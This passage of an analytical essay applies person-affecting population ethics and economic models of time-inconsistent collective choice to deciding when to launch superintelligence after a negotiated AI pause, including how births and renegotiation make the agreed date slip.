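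These dates are rough and depend on the assumption that safety progresses slowly and steadily for decades. Bostrom's advice not to fixate on the original model's specific numbers applies here too. The UN's figures for births may also be too high. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the UN projected in 2019 that the population would reach 10.9 billion by 2100 and still be growing, but in 2024 it projected a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. With fewer births, the current population would look more like the surviving signers, and the slip would be smaller.

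How far the date slips depends mostly on the length of the pause. In a pause of a few months, less than 1% of the population is new, and with the rapid safety progress that would justify such a short pause, the best date moves by a day or so, which is too little to matter in a negotiation. Over decades of slow progress, the date moves by years, which can be enough to reverse what people want from an agreement. In the example based on UN figures, someone who wanted a launch in year 18 for the sake of the people alive when the agreement was made might reluctantly agree to wait until year 20. If she applied the same principle in year 20 to the people alive by then, she would think the launch was too early.

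## Which person-affecting views change their verdict as people are born?

The planner in the eighty-year world, whose launch date slips from year 11.3 to year 16.2, counts only the people alive on the day she decides. This is presentism, the simplest person-affecting view. Planners with other person-affecting views count people born during a pause differently, and some of these planners never have a reason to move the date.

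In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley sorts person-affecting views by whom they treat as "extra", meaning people whose good doesn't count in the same way as everyone else's. Presentists set aside people who don't exist yet, necessitarians set aside anyone whose existence depends on the choice at hand, and actualists set aside anyone who never actually exists. Instead of setting a group aside, harm-minimisers try to reduce how far people fall short of the best life they could have had, and they hold that nobody falls short in an outcome where they never exist.

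Suppose a girl is born in year 10 of a long pause. Whether she would have existed under a different launch date partly determines whether a planner counts her in year 0 and in year 15, when she is five.

### Different dates, different children

A person born under one AI timeline almost certainly wouldn't have been born under another, because changing the date also changes who is conceived. *How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson 2023) treats it as obvious that any act with a large effect on the distant future leads to an almost entirely different population within several centuries.

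A pause would probably change who is born faster than that. Couples who expect superintelligence in year 11 will make different plans from couples who expect it in year 16, and even a couple who ignore the news may conceive at a slightly different moment and so have a different child. About 100 million children are already in the womb on the day of the signing, and most of them will be born whichever date the negotiators choose, but few of the children born in year 10 would exist under any other date.

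Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Wilkinson retells an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a community can either use up certain resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. That looks like a bad choice, but it makes none of those later people worse off, because different people would have been born if the community had conserved the resources.

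Person-affecting views differ on how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Suppose we can create either a healthy child with a welfare of 100 or a different, unhealthy child with a welfare of 1. On what Thornley calls a narrow view, we may create either, since each child exists in only one of the outcomes. On a wide view, we must create the healthy child, because we compare the two children as if they were one person. During a pause, about 135 million people are born each year. A planner with a narrow view sees them as people who exist only because of the launch date she picked. A planner with a wide view sees the same number of births happening under any date, as long as no launch has killed everyone, so she can ask which date would be best for those children.

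### One girl, four planners

A presentist leaves the girl out in year 0 and counts her fully in year 15, although the presentist has learned nothing new. One reader of *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, an online essay about these views, mocks this with the example of a presentist who is deciding whether to pay for something that will benefit a child, and who knows that the mother has just gone into labour. Before deciding, she would have to phone the hospital to find out whether the child has been born.

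She could stop the drift by permanently counting only the people alive at the signing. The date then stays at year 11.3, but the girl never counts, even though an older brother born the week before the signing always would.

A necessitarian who takes the narrow view also doesn't count the girl in year 0, because an earlier launch would have prevented her birth. In year 15 the girl exists whatever the planner does next, so the necessitarian counts her, and the launch date slips as it does for the presentist. The two planners disagree only in unusual cases, such as one from the discussion of the same essay. The last living creature on Earth is about to die and can leave the planet pristine or wreck it. An alien will soon be born far away, whatever happens here, and will one day come to live on Earth. Only the necessitarian sees anything wrong with wrecking the planet.

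One commenter defends the necessitarian by pointing out that by year 15 she has learned which girl was born. That is true, but it shouldn't change the launch date, because she would make the same change in year 15 whichever children were born.

An actualist counts everyone who ever exists, so she counts the girl from the start if the girl will in fact be born, and no birth during the pause changes whom she counts. The difficulty is that whom the actualist counts depends on her own decision. If the launch takes place in year 20, the girl had a claim all along, but if it takes place in year 5, she never exists and never had one. Thornley notes that on a strong version of actualism, we can be required to create someone if we are going to create her, and required not to if we aren't. Several launch dates could then each be right once chosen, because each leads to people who would never have existed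 under the others.

Suppose the actualist sets this complication aside, considers only people born before the launch, and pairs them up across dates as a wide planner would. In the eighty-year world, she then decides in year 0 to launch in year 16.2. The people alive in year 16.2 will want the launch then, so she has no reason to change the date as children are born.

The harm-minimiser favours an earlier launch than any of the others. In the eighty-year world, the girl would do best if the launch came just before her eightieth birthday, in year 90, when the risk would have fallen to about 8%. Compared with that, a launch in year 16.2 leaves her with a shortfall of about 465 years of expected life. If the launch happens in year 5 and she is never born, she has no shortfall. Every child born during the pause therefore adds a harm that an earlier launch would have avoided. On these assumptions,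 the added harms outweigh the benefit of waiting whenever the risk is below about 55%, so a harm-minimiser who takes the narrow view and starts from a 50% risk doesn't pause. The harm-minimiser's verdict never changes over time, but most people would find it strange to launch early in order to prevent the birth of children who would have good lives.

The table gives each planner's dates in the eighty-year world, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year.

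| Planner | Counts the girl in year 0? | Counts her in year 15? | Date chosen in year 0 | Date after replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentist | no | yes | year 11.3 | year 16.2 |
| Planner who counts only the signers | no | no | year 11.3 | year 11.3 |
| Necessitarian (narrow) | no | yes | year 11.3 | year 16.2 |
| Actualist (wide, as above) | yes, if she will be born | yes | year 16.2 | year 16.2 |
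| Harm-minimiser (narrow) | only in outcomes where she exists | yes | at once | at once |

### Children who are sure to be born

The necessitarian's date would slip less if she could be sure of more births. If the agreement rules out any launch before year 10, ten years of births will happen whichever later date she picks, and if she takes the wide view, she can count those children in year 0. She then chooses year 14.4 instead of 11.3, and replanning moves the date by less than two years instead of 4.9.

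However, no one who would be born after the earliest possible launch is certain to exist, because the launch may kill their parents. Launching a superintelligence is a risky choice, and Thornley calls it an open question how to extend person-affecting views to such choices. A planner who counts these possible children anyway, and treats it as a loss if they never exist, reasons like an impersonal planner.

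Counting even some future people changes the launch date a great deal. Suppose she counts everyone who would be born in the next hundred years, assuming that births continue at the same rate after a successful launch and that each of those children would live for 1,400 years. In year 0 she plans to launch in about year 36. By then, her hundred-year window includes another 36 years of births, so she postpones the launch. If she keeps reconsidering, she launches in about year 44 or 45. This delay of about eight years is longer than the presentist's, but it is a smaller share of the planned wait. Counting births up to a fixed number of years ahead therefore doesn't stop her from postponing, because the cut-off moves forward as time passes. A longtermist avoids this problem because she has no cut-off.

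### Better for whom?

Economists came across the same difficulty when they asked how many children people should have. Partha Dasgupta (1988), in *Lives and well-being*, argued that we shouldn't expect a single ethical ranking of outcomes when the size of future generations is itself a choice. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, sets out the theory that Dasgupta developed, in which each population has its own ranking. If J is a population, the value of an outcome relative to J is

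(total well-being of the members of J) + t × (total well-being of everyone else who exists)

where t is a weight between 0 and 1. In one of Broome's examples, parents with one child are wondering whether to have another. The numbers stand for each person's well-being.

| Option | Each parent | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two children, with the first favoured | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| One child | 4 | 5 | doesn't exist |
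| Two children, treated equally | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If t is less than a quarter, the existing family of three ranks favouring the first child highest (14 + t), then having only one child (13), then treating two children equally (12 + 4t). But if they have a second child, the family of four ranks equal treatment (16) above favouring the first child (15), so a birth the parents planned has reversed the ranking of these two options.

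Dasgupta first compares options that contain the same people, using those people's own ranking. Equal treatment ranks above favouritism, so favouritism is eliminated. The existing family then uses its own ranking to compare the remaining options and decides against a second child.

Broome doubts that this makes sense. If the parents ought to do whatever is better relative to the population at the time, they should try to arrange for favouritism until the second child is conceived, and for equal treatment afterwards. Broome finds that implausible and thinks they should plan on equal treatment from the beginning. But then the existing family's ranking doesn't determine what they ought to do, and since it gives some weight to outsiders, it doesn't simply describe the family's own interests either. Broome also rejects Dasgupta's comparison of unborn children to outsiders with a weaker claim on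 the community, because an outsider already exists and may want to be let in, whereas nobody is waiting to be born.

In *Birth and Death*, Dasgupta argues that the charge of incoherence arises only if someone tries to judge outcomes "from nowhere". On Dasgupta's theory, we always judge them from some actual state of affairs, and the ranking can depend on which one. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the rankings contradict each other, since "better relative to three people" and "better relative to four" are different claims. But it doesn't tell the parents what to do when they can foresee both rankings, and a planner at the start of a pause has the same problem.

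Dasgupta's two stages suggest an answer for her. The nearest equivalent in a pause would be to rule out any date that the population alive by then would want to change. Year 16.2 passes this test, but year 11.3 does not. Strotz's advice for people who can't bind themselves also leads to year 16.2. Strotz's planner accepts the later date because she can't stop her successors from changing an earlier one, while a follower of Dasgupta accepts it because the enlarged population's judgment has moral authority over her own.

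Dasgupta also treats population decisions as a game between generations. In *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta’s Birth and Death*, Maskin accepts this but objects that each generation in Dasgupta's model takes later generations' decisions as fixed. Those decisions depend on what the present generation does, so it should work out how later generations would respond to each of its options. A planner in year 0 follows Maskin's advice when she foresees that her successors will wait until year 16.2 and considers whether to launch now instead.

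A negotiated agreement may not avoid all this. Dasgupta (1997), in *Population, consumption and resources*, thinks theories of contract are little help here because "potential people (as opposed to future people)" can't be parties to any contract. Children born during a pause don't fit neatly into either category. We can be fairly sure that millions will be born in year 10 if the pause lasts that long, but in year 0 each particular child is only a possibility.

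### Losing money on Alice

Many people think that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome shares this intuition but argues in *Should We Value Population?* (2005) that we have to give it up, at least as a claim about which outcomes are better. Suppose a world without Alice is exactly as good as one in which she is slightly happy, and exactly as good as one in which she is very happy. Then the two worlds with Alice must be equally good, but the one in which she is very happy is plainly better.

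*Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* turns this contradiction into a way of losing money. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which looks acceptable to the person making it, that leaves her where she started but poorer. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people, and in favour of making people happy, could begin in a world where Alice will never exist and make three trades:

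1. She accepts one cent to switch to a world where Alice will be slightly happy, because she is neutral about adding Alice.
2. She pays a dollar to make Alice very happy instead, because Alice is now going to exist and it is good to improve her life.
3. She accepts one cent to switch back to the world without Alice, because she is neutral about that too.

She has lost 98 cents and changed nothing.

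A commenter on the essay replies that each of the main person-affecting views blocks one of the trades. A presentist won't pay the dollar, because Alice doesn't exist yet. A necessitarian won't pay it either, because Alice's existence still depends on the trader's choices. An actualist may refuse the last cent, because if she refuses, Alice will actually exist and Alice's happiness will matter. A harm-minimiser refuses the first cent, because a slightly happy Alice would fall short of the very happy life she could have had. The essay's author accepts the reply but thinks the loose intuition is closer to what most people believe. The author described three of these views to someone unfamiliar with the field, who found them all intuitively ridiculous.

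The presentist's defence works only if all the trades happen before Alice is born. Another commenter supposes that the presentist accepts the first cent, Alice is born, and somebody then offers to improve Alice's life for a dollar, which the presentist now pays. She refuses the last trade, because the only way back to a world without Alice would be to kill her, so the money pump stops. But she has ended up with a very happy Alice and 99 cents less, which is worse for the people who existed at the beginning than never having had Alice. If she had foreseen this, she would have refused the first cent to stop herself from later doing what she would by then think right. One reader objects that an ethical system shouldn't require people to frustrate their own future choices. Another sees nothing odd in it, since a couple who know they would feel bound to work very hard for a child can reasonably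 decide not to have one.

A planner who changes the date during a pause is much like the presentist with Alice. No one can take her through a complete cycle of trades, because she can't undo births or return to year 0, but someone could still profit from her. In the eighty-year world, a date that her successors can't change is worth up to 5.7 years of life to the average signer, so in year 0 she would pay well for a contract that fixes the launch in year 11.3. In year 11.3, the people then alive would gain an average of about 2.4 years each from delaying the launch to year 16.2, so she would pay again to cancel the contract. She would then have paid twice for the launch date she would have reached without any contract, and most of the people who bear the second cost would also have borne the first.

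The losses are limited, though. If she then bought another contract, for a launch in year 14.7, it would be worth only about half a year to each person, and later contracts would be worth even less. A planner who foresaw the cancellation would pay nothing for the first contract unless it could not be cancelled. Her changing verdict therefore doesn't prove that she is irrational, but it is a reason not to spend much on arrangements that her successors can easily undo.

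People who insist on consistency even when a decision affects who is born may have to give up person-affecting views altogether. In *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights*, Hammond (1988) extended a theory of consistent choice over time to such decisions. Under some further conditions, including that distant ancestors make no ethical difference, the result was classical utilitarianism, an impersonal view. A presentist can reject one of those conditions or accept that her plans will sometimes change when children are born.

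### Would every past generation have gambled?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where Bostrom posted the paper on optimal timing, had a different objection. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as Bostrom's planner does, they would have risked everything for extremely small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago, or at least grown far more slowly.

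Bostrom's now-or-never calculation compares 40 years of remaining life with 1,400, which makes the gamble worth taking at any catastrophe risk below about 97%. A generation that accepted such a bet would be reckless in the way Habryka has in mind.

But no earlier generation had even a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. If a programme of alchemy had a one in a million chance of finding an elixir of life, it would have added about half a day to each person's life expectancy, so even people who cared only about themselves shouldn't have sacrificed much for it. They should have accepted an added extinction risk of up to 34 in a million, because success would give each person 34 times as many years as extinction would take away. If 400 generations in a row had each taken that risk, the chance that one of them destroyed humanity would be about 1.4%. They would also have needed some way to endanger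 everyone, which alchemy didn't provide, since a bad elixir would kill only the person who drank it.

The result is very sensitive to the odds, however. If each generation had a one in 10,000 chance of success and ran the largest risk it thought worthwhile, humanity would have had about a 74% chance of dying out within 400 generations and only about a 2% chance of finding the elixir in that time. A generation that trusted its alchemists too much, and believed they had a 1% chance of success, would have accepted a 34% risk of extinction. So Habryka is probably wrong that the reasoning would have destroyed humanity long ago, at least if people had judged their chances realistically. But the rule is dangerous when overconfident people apply it, and the danger grows if each generation applies it afresh, because no generation counts the people who will live with the risk after it.

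Habryka suggested another test, which doesn't depend on the odds. In it, everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until they die. Habryka is confident that almost any elected politician would call this a catastrophe, but a presentist who counts only people's own welfare would have to say that nothing has gone wrong. Bostrom replied that governments seem to act much more to benefit current citizens than out of equal concern for everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that people don't care equally about future generations, but said that caring less about them is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

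## Can any fair way of adding up people's interests avoid the problem?

Some planners avoid changing the launch date by counting different people. Another possible remedy is to add up the same people's interests differently. Economists have studied this since at least the 1960s, usually by considering planners who decide how much a society should save and consume. They have found rules that keep a plan stable, but each has a drawback.

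### Thirty loaves

Calvo and Obstfeld (1985), in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, study a planner who divides a society's output between people of different ages. Unlike a presentist, she counts everyone's interests, including those of the unborn. Even so, several plausible ways of adding up those interests would lead her to abandon her own plans.

To see the problem in a small example, suppose people live for two periods and each person, at birth, gives old age half the weight of youth. Anna is born in period 1, and Ben is born in period 2, when Anna is old. In period 1, a planner decides how to divide the 30 loaves of bread that will be available in period 2. The planner adds the value of Anna's life, seen from period 1, to the value of Ben's life, seen from his birth, so bread in period 2 has a weight of a half for Anna and 1 for Ben. If the value of bread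 to each of them is the logarithm of the number of loaves they get, so that each extra loaf adds less than the one before, the best plan gives Anna 10 loaves and Ben 20.

When period 2 arrives, the planner adds up what remains of each life, as valued from that point. Anna's old age is now the present, so it gets the same full weight as Ben's youth, and the best division is 15 loaves each. Ben loses five loaves, although the planner knew in period 1 that he would be born and how much bread there would be.

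Calvo and Obstfeld's solution is to keep valuing each life from its date of birth. Anna's old age then still has a weight of a half in period 2, and the planner keeps to 10 and 20. The general proof is short. If W(0) is the total that the planner maximises in year 0 and W(T) is the total she maximises in year T, then

W(0) = W(T) + R

where R is the well-being that people enjoy between the two dates. By year T, R is in the past and nobody can change it. If another plan could raise W(T) from there, it would also have raised W(0), so the original plan would not have been the best one.

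Two other rules fail. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed counting only people born from the planning date onwards. A planner who applies this rule in period 2 leaves Anna out and gives Ben all 30 loaves. Samuelson avoided this by requiring the planner to treat old people's consumption as fixed, but Calvo and Obstfeld point out that he suggested no institution to enforce this. The other rule treats everyone alive as if they had just been born. It is consistent only if the planner discounts later generations at the same rate as people discount their own futures.

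Calvo and Obstfeld concede that valuing lives from birth may seem unnatural, since the planner cares about what happens to the living from now on. The method can also disadvantage old people. If people discount their own futures at 2% a year and the planner doesn't discount later generations, the coming year counts about a fifth as much for an eighty-year-old as for a newborn. In a decision about pausing AI, that would give less weight to the people with the most to lose by waiting. The planner could restore equal weights by discounting later generations at 2% as well, but few longtermists would accept that.

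Valuing lives from birth doesn't solve the problem for a presentist. The proof works only if the year 0 total already includes everyone who will count in year T, and a presentist's total leaves out the children born in between.

*Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* (Calvo and Obstfeld, 1988) distinguishes this problem from another that arises in a market economy. Even a government with a consistent way of adding up people's interests may break its plans if its taxes are too crude, for example if it has to tax everyone alive the same amount.

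### Constantine and Patience

Calvo and Obstfeld assume that everyone discounts the future at the same rate, but people disagree widely about what that rate should be. Martin Weitzman asked many economists what rate to use for long-term projects such as limiting climate change. Their answers averaged 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94% (Deng, Yu and Zhang, 2023, *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*).

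Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that differences in how much people discount the future can make a group inconsistent even if nobody is born or dies. In their example, Constantine and Patience form a household. Constantine values a benefit tomorrow at half as much as the same benefit today, and Patience values it at four-fifths as much. They share everything and choose the option with the larger combined value.

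Suppose they can each have 10 units of enjoyment today or 15 tomorrow. Today's option is worth 20 in total and tomorrow's is worth 7.5 + 12 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If the choice is between 10 tomorrow and 15 the day after, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait. But when tomorrow comes, they face the first choice again and take the 10. The further off a benefit is, the more of its total value comes from Patience, so the household is more patient when choosing between two future days than between today and tomorrow.

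Jackson and Yariv prove a general result for groups whose members share a stream of benefits and each discount it at a constant rate. They assume that the group's ranking of streams is smooth and that the group prefers one stream to another whenever every member does. If the members' discount rates differ, the ranking can be consistent, as Jackson and Yariv define it, only if it uses one member's rate. If no two members have the same rate, a consistent ranking must follow that member's preferences entirely. The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), states that every efficient and non-dictatorial method "must be time-inconsistent".

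The group cannot avoid the problem by agreeing on a discount rate in the middle. In a simple example, one person cares only about today and another cares equally about three periods. A compromise planner gives the periods weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The table shows how each of them values three streams of benefits.

| Benefits in the three periods | Cares only about today | Cares equally about all periods | Compromise planner |
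|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 31 | 17 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 29 | 17.25 |

Both people prefer the second stream to the first, but the planner prefers the first. The second stream moves benefits from the middle period to the beginning and the end. The impatient person likes the early gain and the patient person likes the late one, but the planner gives the middle loss more weight relative to the early gain than the impatient person does, and more weight relative to the late gain than the patient person does. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a pair of streams whenever the planner's discount rate differs from every member's.

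Voting doesn't solve the problem either. If the compromise planner becomes a third voter, different majorities prefer the second stream to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

Jackson and Yariv also asked 60 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose payments for groups of three. The experimenters assigned the group members' discount factors, and nobody waited for money. One choice was between an earlier payment worth 105, 105 and 80 to the three members and a later one worth 32, 144 and 80. When both payments were delayed, the earlier one was worth 21, 95 and 80, and the later one 6, 130 and 80. Someone who maximises the total would take the earlier payment in the first case (290 against 256) and the later one in the second (216 against 196). More than a third of the subjects did this. Over several such pairs, Jackson and Yariv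 classed 75% of subjects as biased towards the present and only one subject as consistent.

### Changing the weights

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that this definition of consistency combines two separate properties, time invariance and stationarity. Stationarity means that a choice made today between two options stays the same if both are postponed by the same amount. Constantine and Patience's preferences aren't stationary, because today they prefer 10 now to 15 tomorrow, but prefer 15 in two days to 10 tomorrow. They will break their plan only if they give themselves equal weights again tomorrow, as time invariance requires.

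Any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. A group that takes account of members with different discount rates can't have stationary preferences, so it must give up either consistency or invariance.

To stay consistent, the household must multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor every day. On day 1, Constantine's weight is then 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. Taking 10 at once is worth 13 and waiting for 15 is worth 13.35, so they keep to the plan. Millner and Heal prove that a group that ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' values has consistent preferences only if the weights change in these proportions.

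Millner and Heal also argue that Jackson and Yariv's experiment didn't test time consistency, because nobody asked the subjects to choose again after time had passed. For evidence on real groups, they cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. The study strongly rejected a model in which all members of a household share one discount rate, but gave considerable support to one in which the members' weights shift over time. A later version of *Collective intertemporal choice* adds that planners can achieve the best outcome if the group's preferences are consistent, but not if they are time-invariant.

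### Survivors and newcomers

If people discount the future only because they may die, the weights change in the right way without any unfairness, even though it may seem unfair that Constantine loses influence simply because he is impatient. Suppose a planner serves 100 frail people, half of whom die each year, and 100 sturdy people, a fifth of whom die each year. She can give every survivor a benefit of 10 next year or 15 the year after. Next year 130 people will be alive, for a total benefit of 1,300. The year after, 89 will be alive, for a total of 1,335, so she plans to wait.

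A year later, 50 frail and 80 sturdy people remain. The planner counts each of them equally, gets totals of 1,300 and 1,335 again, and keeps to her plan. The groups' weights have fallen to 0.5 and 0.8 of their original values, as Millner and Heal require, because those are the fractions of each group that remain.

A fixed group can therefore stay consistent even if its members have very different death rates, because the survivors keep using the original sum of interests. The same is true of the people who sign a pause on AI. A planner who counts only the signers keeps consistency but gives up time invariance, and a planner who counts whoever is alive at the time does the reverse.

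Suppose that a similar person replaces everyone who dies, so that after a year there are again 100 frail and 100 sturdy people. With the newcomers counted, taking the benefit at once is now worth 2,000 and waiting is worth 1,950, so the planner abandons her plan to wait.

Turnover makes this planner less patient, whereas it makes the planner in the eighty-year world more patient. It can also bring a launch forward. Suppose half the signers have a yearly death rate of 1% and the other half 4%, which gives Bostrom's average of 2.5%. Suppose also that catastrophe risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The signers with the higher death rate tend to die sooner, so the average rate among the survivors falls, and the best launch date for the signers is year 10.1. But if similar people replace those who die, the average stays at 2.5%, and planners who keep reconsidering the date will launch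 in year 9.4, about nine months early.

Whether turnover makes the date earlier or later depends on whether newcomers are more or less likely to die soon than the surviving signers. In this example they are more likely to, because the sturdier signers tend to survive. In a real population, frail people of any age also tend to die first, but the survivors grow older, and this has a larger effect. Turnover therefore makes the date later.

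Research on irreversible investment also gives different answers for different decisions. In *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting* (Wei and Wei, 2024), a firm that is more impatient about the near future than about the distant future expands its capacity earlier. In an earlier model by Ebert and colleagues, the same kind of impatience delays investment. Wei and Wei attribute the difference to what "investment" means in each model. In the earlier model, investing ends uncertainty and brings an immediate benefit, while in theirs it means taking on a larger and riskier project.

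### Choosing a single date

Jackson and Yariv's theorem is less of an obstacle to choosing a launch date than to planning a society's consumption. The proof relies on moving benefits between at least three periods, and Jackson and Yariv note that compromise is easier when the group is choosing when to receive a single benefit. For example, if Constantine and Patience used their average discount factor of 0.65, they would value 15 tomorrow at 9.75 and take 10 today, whichever day they were asked.

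Requiring unanimity also rules out very few lengths of pause. In the eighty-year world, a later end date helps the people who live to see it and harms those who die waiting, so any change of date within the next 80 years makes somebody worse off.

A planner could choose a risk threshold, such as 36%, and launch when the risk falls to it. This rule is consistent and time-invariant, and it never overrides a unanimous preference. In the eighty-year world, it leads to a launch in year 16.2, and the people alive then will agree with that date. But the signers would have done better with a launch in year 11.3. And if the mix of ages changes, 36% may no longer be best for the people alive, but a planner who keeps the threshold fixed won't adjust the date to suit them.

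### Planners who foresee their successors

If a planner keeps an inconsistent rule, the outcome may depend on what she expects later planners to do. A naive planner chooses the plan that looks best today and assumes her successors will follow it. A sophisticated planner works out what they will actually do and plans accordingly.

Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, apply the distinction to overlapping generations. Their planner values unborn people from birth and treats everyone alive as newly born, which is one of the rules that Calvo and Obstfeld found inconsistent. Suppose that people die at a rate of 2% a year and discount their own futures at 3%, while the planner discounts later generations at 1%. The weight she gives to consumption t years ahead is then

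½e^(−0.05t) + ½e^(−0.01t)

The planner is like a household whose two members discount at 5% and 1%. She discounts the coming year at 3%, but a year 50 years away at about 1.5%. When that year arrives, her successor will discount it at 3% and spend more than she wanted. A naive planner ignores this, while a sophisticated one may save more now to make up for it.

Even sophisticated planners may not know where their plans will lead. With these figures, the economy in Ekeland and Lazrak's model can settle at any level of capital that yields between about 1.7% and 3% a year. Several patterns of behaviour can each be stable, provided every planner expects her successors to follow the same one.

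In the eighty-year world, naive and sophisticated planners both launch in year 16.2, but only a sophisticated planner predicts that date from the start and can give the other side in a negotiation an accurate forecast.

Naive and sophisticated planners may behave differently if the naive ones would keep postponing forever. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) describes a smoker who never quits because they keep recalculating when to do it. In the eighty-year world, a naive planner who counted only people under 60 would never launch either. A sophisticated planner who believed her successors would never launch would launch at any risk below about 96%. But her successors could reason the same way, so she might do better to wait for one of them to launch at a lower risk.

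### A decision that no one can reverse

Most of these models concern consumption, which each planner can adjust when her turn comes. Deng and colleagues study a decision closer to a launch, in which a planner chooses when to permanently stop a process on behalf of people with different discount rates. The planner's preferences are still inconsistent over time, so they look for stopping rules that no later planner would want to change. There may be several such rules, and in some examples none is best in every situation.

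One such rule is to always launch immediately. If a planner expects her successor to launch an instant later, she gains nothing by waiting. This depends on planners being able to act at every moment. If each planner controlled the launch for a year, and the risk was high and falling quickly, she would gain by waiting out her year even if she expected her successor to launch at once.

In Deng and colleagues' model, stopping produces a payoff and kills no one, whereas an AI launch might kill everyone alive and prevent all later births. Calvo and Obstfeld assume that births continue at a steady rate whatever the planner does, so she only has to decide how to weigh the lives of people who will exist anyway. A planner choosing a launch date also has to decide how bad it would be if later generations never existed, and valuing lives from birth doesn't answer that question.

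A launch also takes the decision away from later planners, whereas a planner who spends too much leaves her successors poorer but still able to save more. A 20-year pause lasts only if every planner along the way chooses to wait.

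## What happens to the bargain when the two sides renegotiate?

Unlike a single planner, who abandons a plan only if she changes her mind, either party to a pacing compromise may ask for new terms even if its goals have not changed. This is likely because the two sides benefit at different times. The longtermists get the delay they want from the first day of the pause, while the negotiators for existing people must wait until the end for the launch they want. By then the longtermists have received everything the agreement promised them, and they may gain more by asking for extra time than by keeping their word.

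### Delay first, launch later

Economists call this the hold-up problem. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains it with a power plant built next to a coal mine. A long-term contract sets the coal's quantity, quality and price, but nobody can list every possible impurity. Ten years later, the mine's owner may be within her rights to supply coal that leaves a lot of ash, which is cheaper to produce but more expensive to burn. She can then charge a high price for cleaner coal. The plant's owner could choose among mines before he built there, but bringing coal from elsewhere would now cost him even more than she charges.

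A long pause could change the parties' positions in the same way. Suppose that without an agreement, developers carry on and launch at once. To make a pause work, governments set up a body that can block a launch. Once this body exists, a failure to agree means the pause continues. In year 20 of a 20-year pause, the longtermists could withhold their consent to a launch until year 40. In the eighty-year world, a quarter of the signers have died by year 20, and nothing can make up for their wait.

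Hart assumes that the exposed party expects this. The plant's owner may build midway between several mines, even though the coal then has further to travel. Negotiators for existing people might likewise refuse a pause that would have benefited both sides. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year, a launch in year 20 gives the average signer about 717 more years of life, compared with 700 from an immediate launch. The longtermists also gain, since the risk falls to 33%. But if the launch slips to year 40, the average signer gets only about 574 years. Negotiators who expect even one such extension should reject the pause. The longtermists' freedom to reopen the agreement could therefore leave them with an immediate launch at a risk of 50%.

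Hart describes a similar problem with debt. A manager owes $80 but has only $40. Her project will earn $100 next year and then end, while the lender could sell the project's assets today for $60. Both would do better if the lender waited in return for a share of the $100. But once the project ends, the lender will have nothing to threaten her with and she could keep all the money, so he sells the assets now. A launch promised for the end of a pause resembles the lender's promised share of the $100.

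### Splitting the difference again and again

To illustrate how far renegotiation could move the date, suppose the two sides always settle halfway between the dates they want, which is roughly how people often settle disputes. The signers' best date is year 11.3, as calculated earlier, and the longtermists want year 60, so they agree on about year 35.7.

When year 35.7 arrives, the risk is down to 24% and the negotiators for existing people want to launch immediately. Year 11.3 has passed and the longtermists still want year 60, so the new midpoint is year 47.8. If the sides renegotiate each time the agreed year arrives, they settle on year 53.9, then year 57.0, and so on towards year 60. Delaying the launch from year 35.7 to year 47.8 lowers the life expectancy of the people alive by an average of about 87 years, and delaying it to year 60 lowers it by about 210.

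The launch date slips because early dates pass while late ones remain available, not because generations turn over. The surviving signers would also want to launch immediately in year 35.7, and renegotiating would delay the launch in the same way even if nobody had been born since the signing. Reopening the talks before the launch is due also delays it. The halfway date becomes year 40 if the sides renegotiate in year 20, and year 45 if they do so in year 30.

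### A date or a level of risk

The sides could instead agree on a level of risk and launch when the risk falls to that level. The risk is 39.8% on the signers' best date and 14.9% in year 60. The midpoint is about 27.3%, which the risk reaches in about year 30.

If the sides reopen the talks at that point, the negotiators for existing people use the current population's threshold, 36.0%. The halfway level falls to 25.5%, and the launch moves to about year 33.4. Further talks change nothing, because the current population's threshold stays at 36.0%, so turnover delays the launch only once, by about three and a half years. Without births, new talks would have brought the launch forward, because the surviving signers' threshold rises as they age. By year 25 it is about 45.5%, and the halfway level between that and the other side's 14.9% is 30.2%. The risk in year 25 is also 30.2%, so the launch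 would happen then.

This stability depends partly on how the sides argue. In year 30, the longtermists could point out that a launch at 36% is no longer possible, because the risk has already fallen to 27.3%. If they insisted on splitting the difference between 27.3% and 14.9%, the new level would be 21.1%, the launch would move to about year 43, and the date would start slipping again. The agreement holds only if both sides accept that a threshold still counts after the risk has fallen below it. Such a threshold seems easier to defend than a demand for a date in the past, because existing people would still accept a risk of 36%.

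The biggest assumption is that both sides agree on the risk. When safety progress is slow, even a modest disagreement about the risk leads to a disagreement of many years about when it has fallen far enough. If the longtermists' estimate is always one and a half times the other side's, it falls to the agreed level 20 years later. Tests may not settle the matter, because the safety tests in Bostrom's model can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Each side would also have a motive to favour the estimates that suited it.

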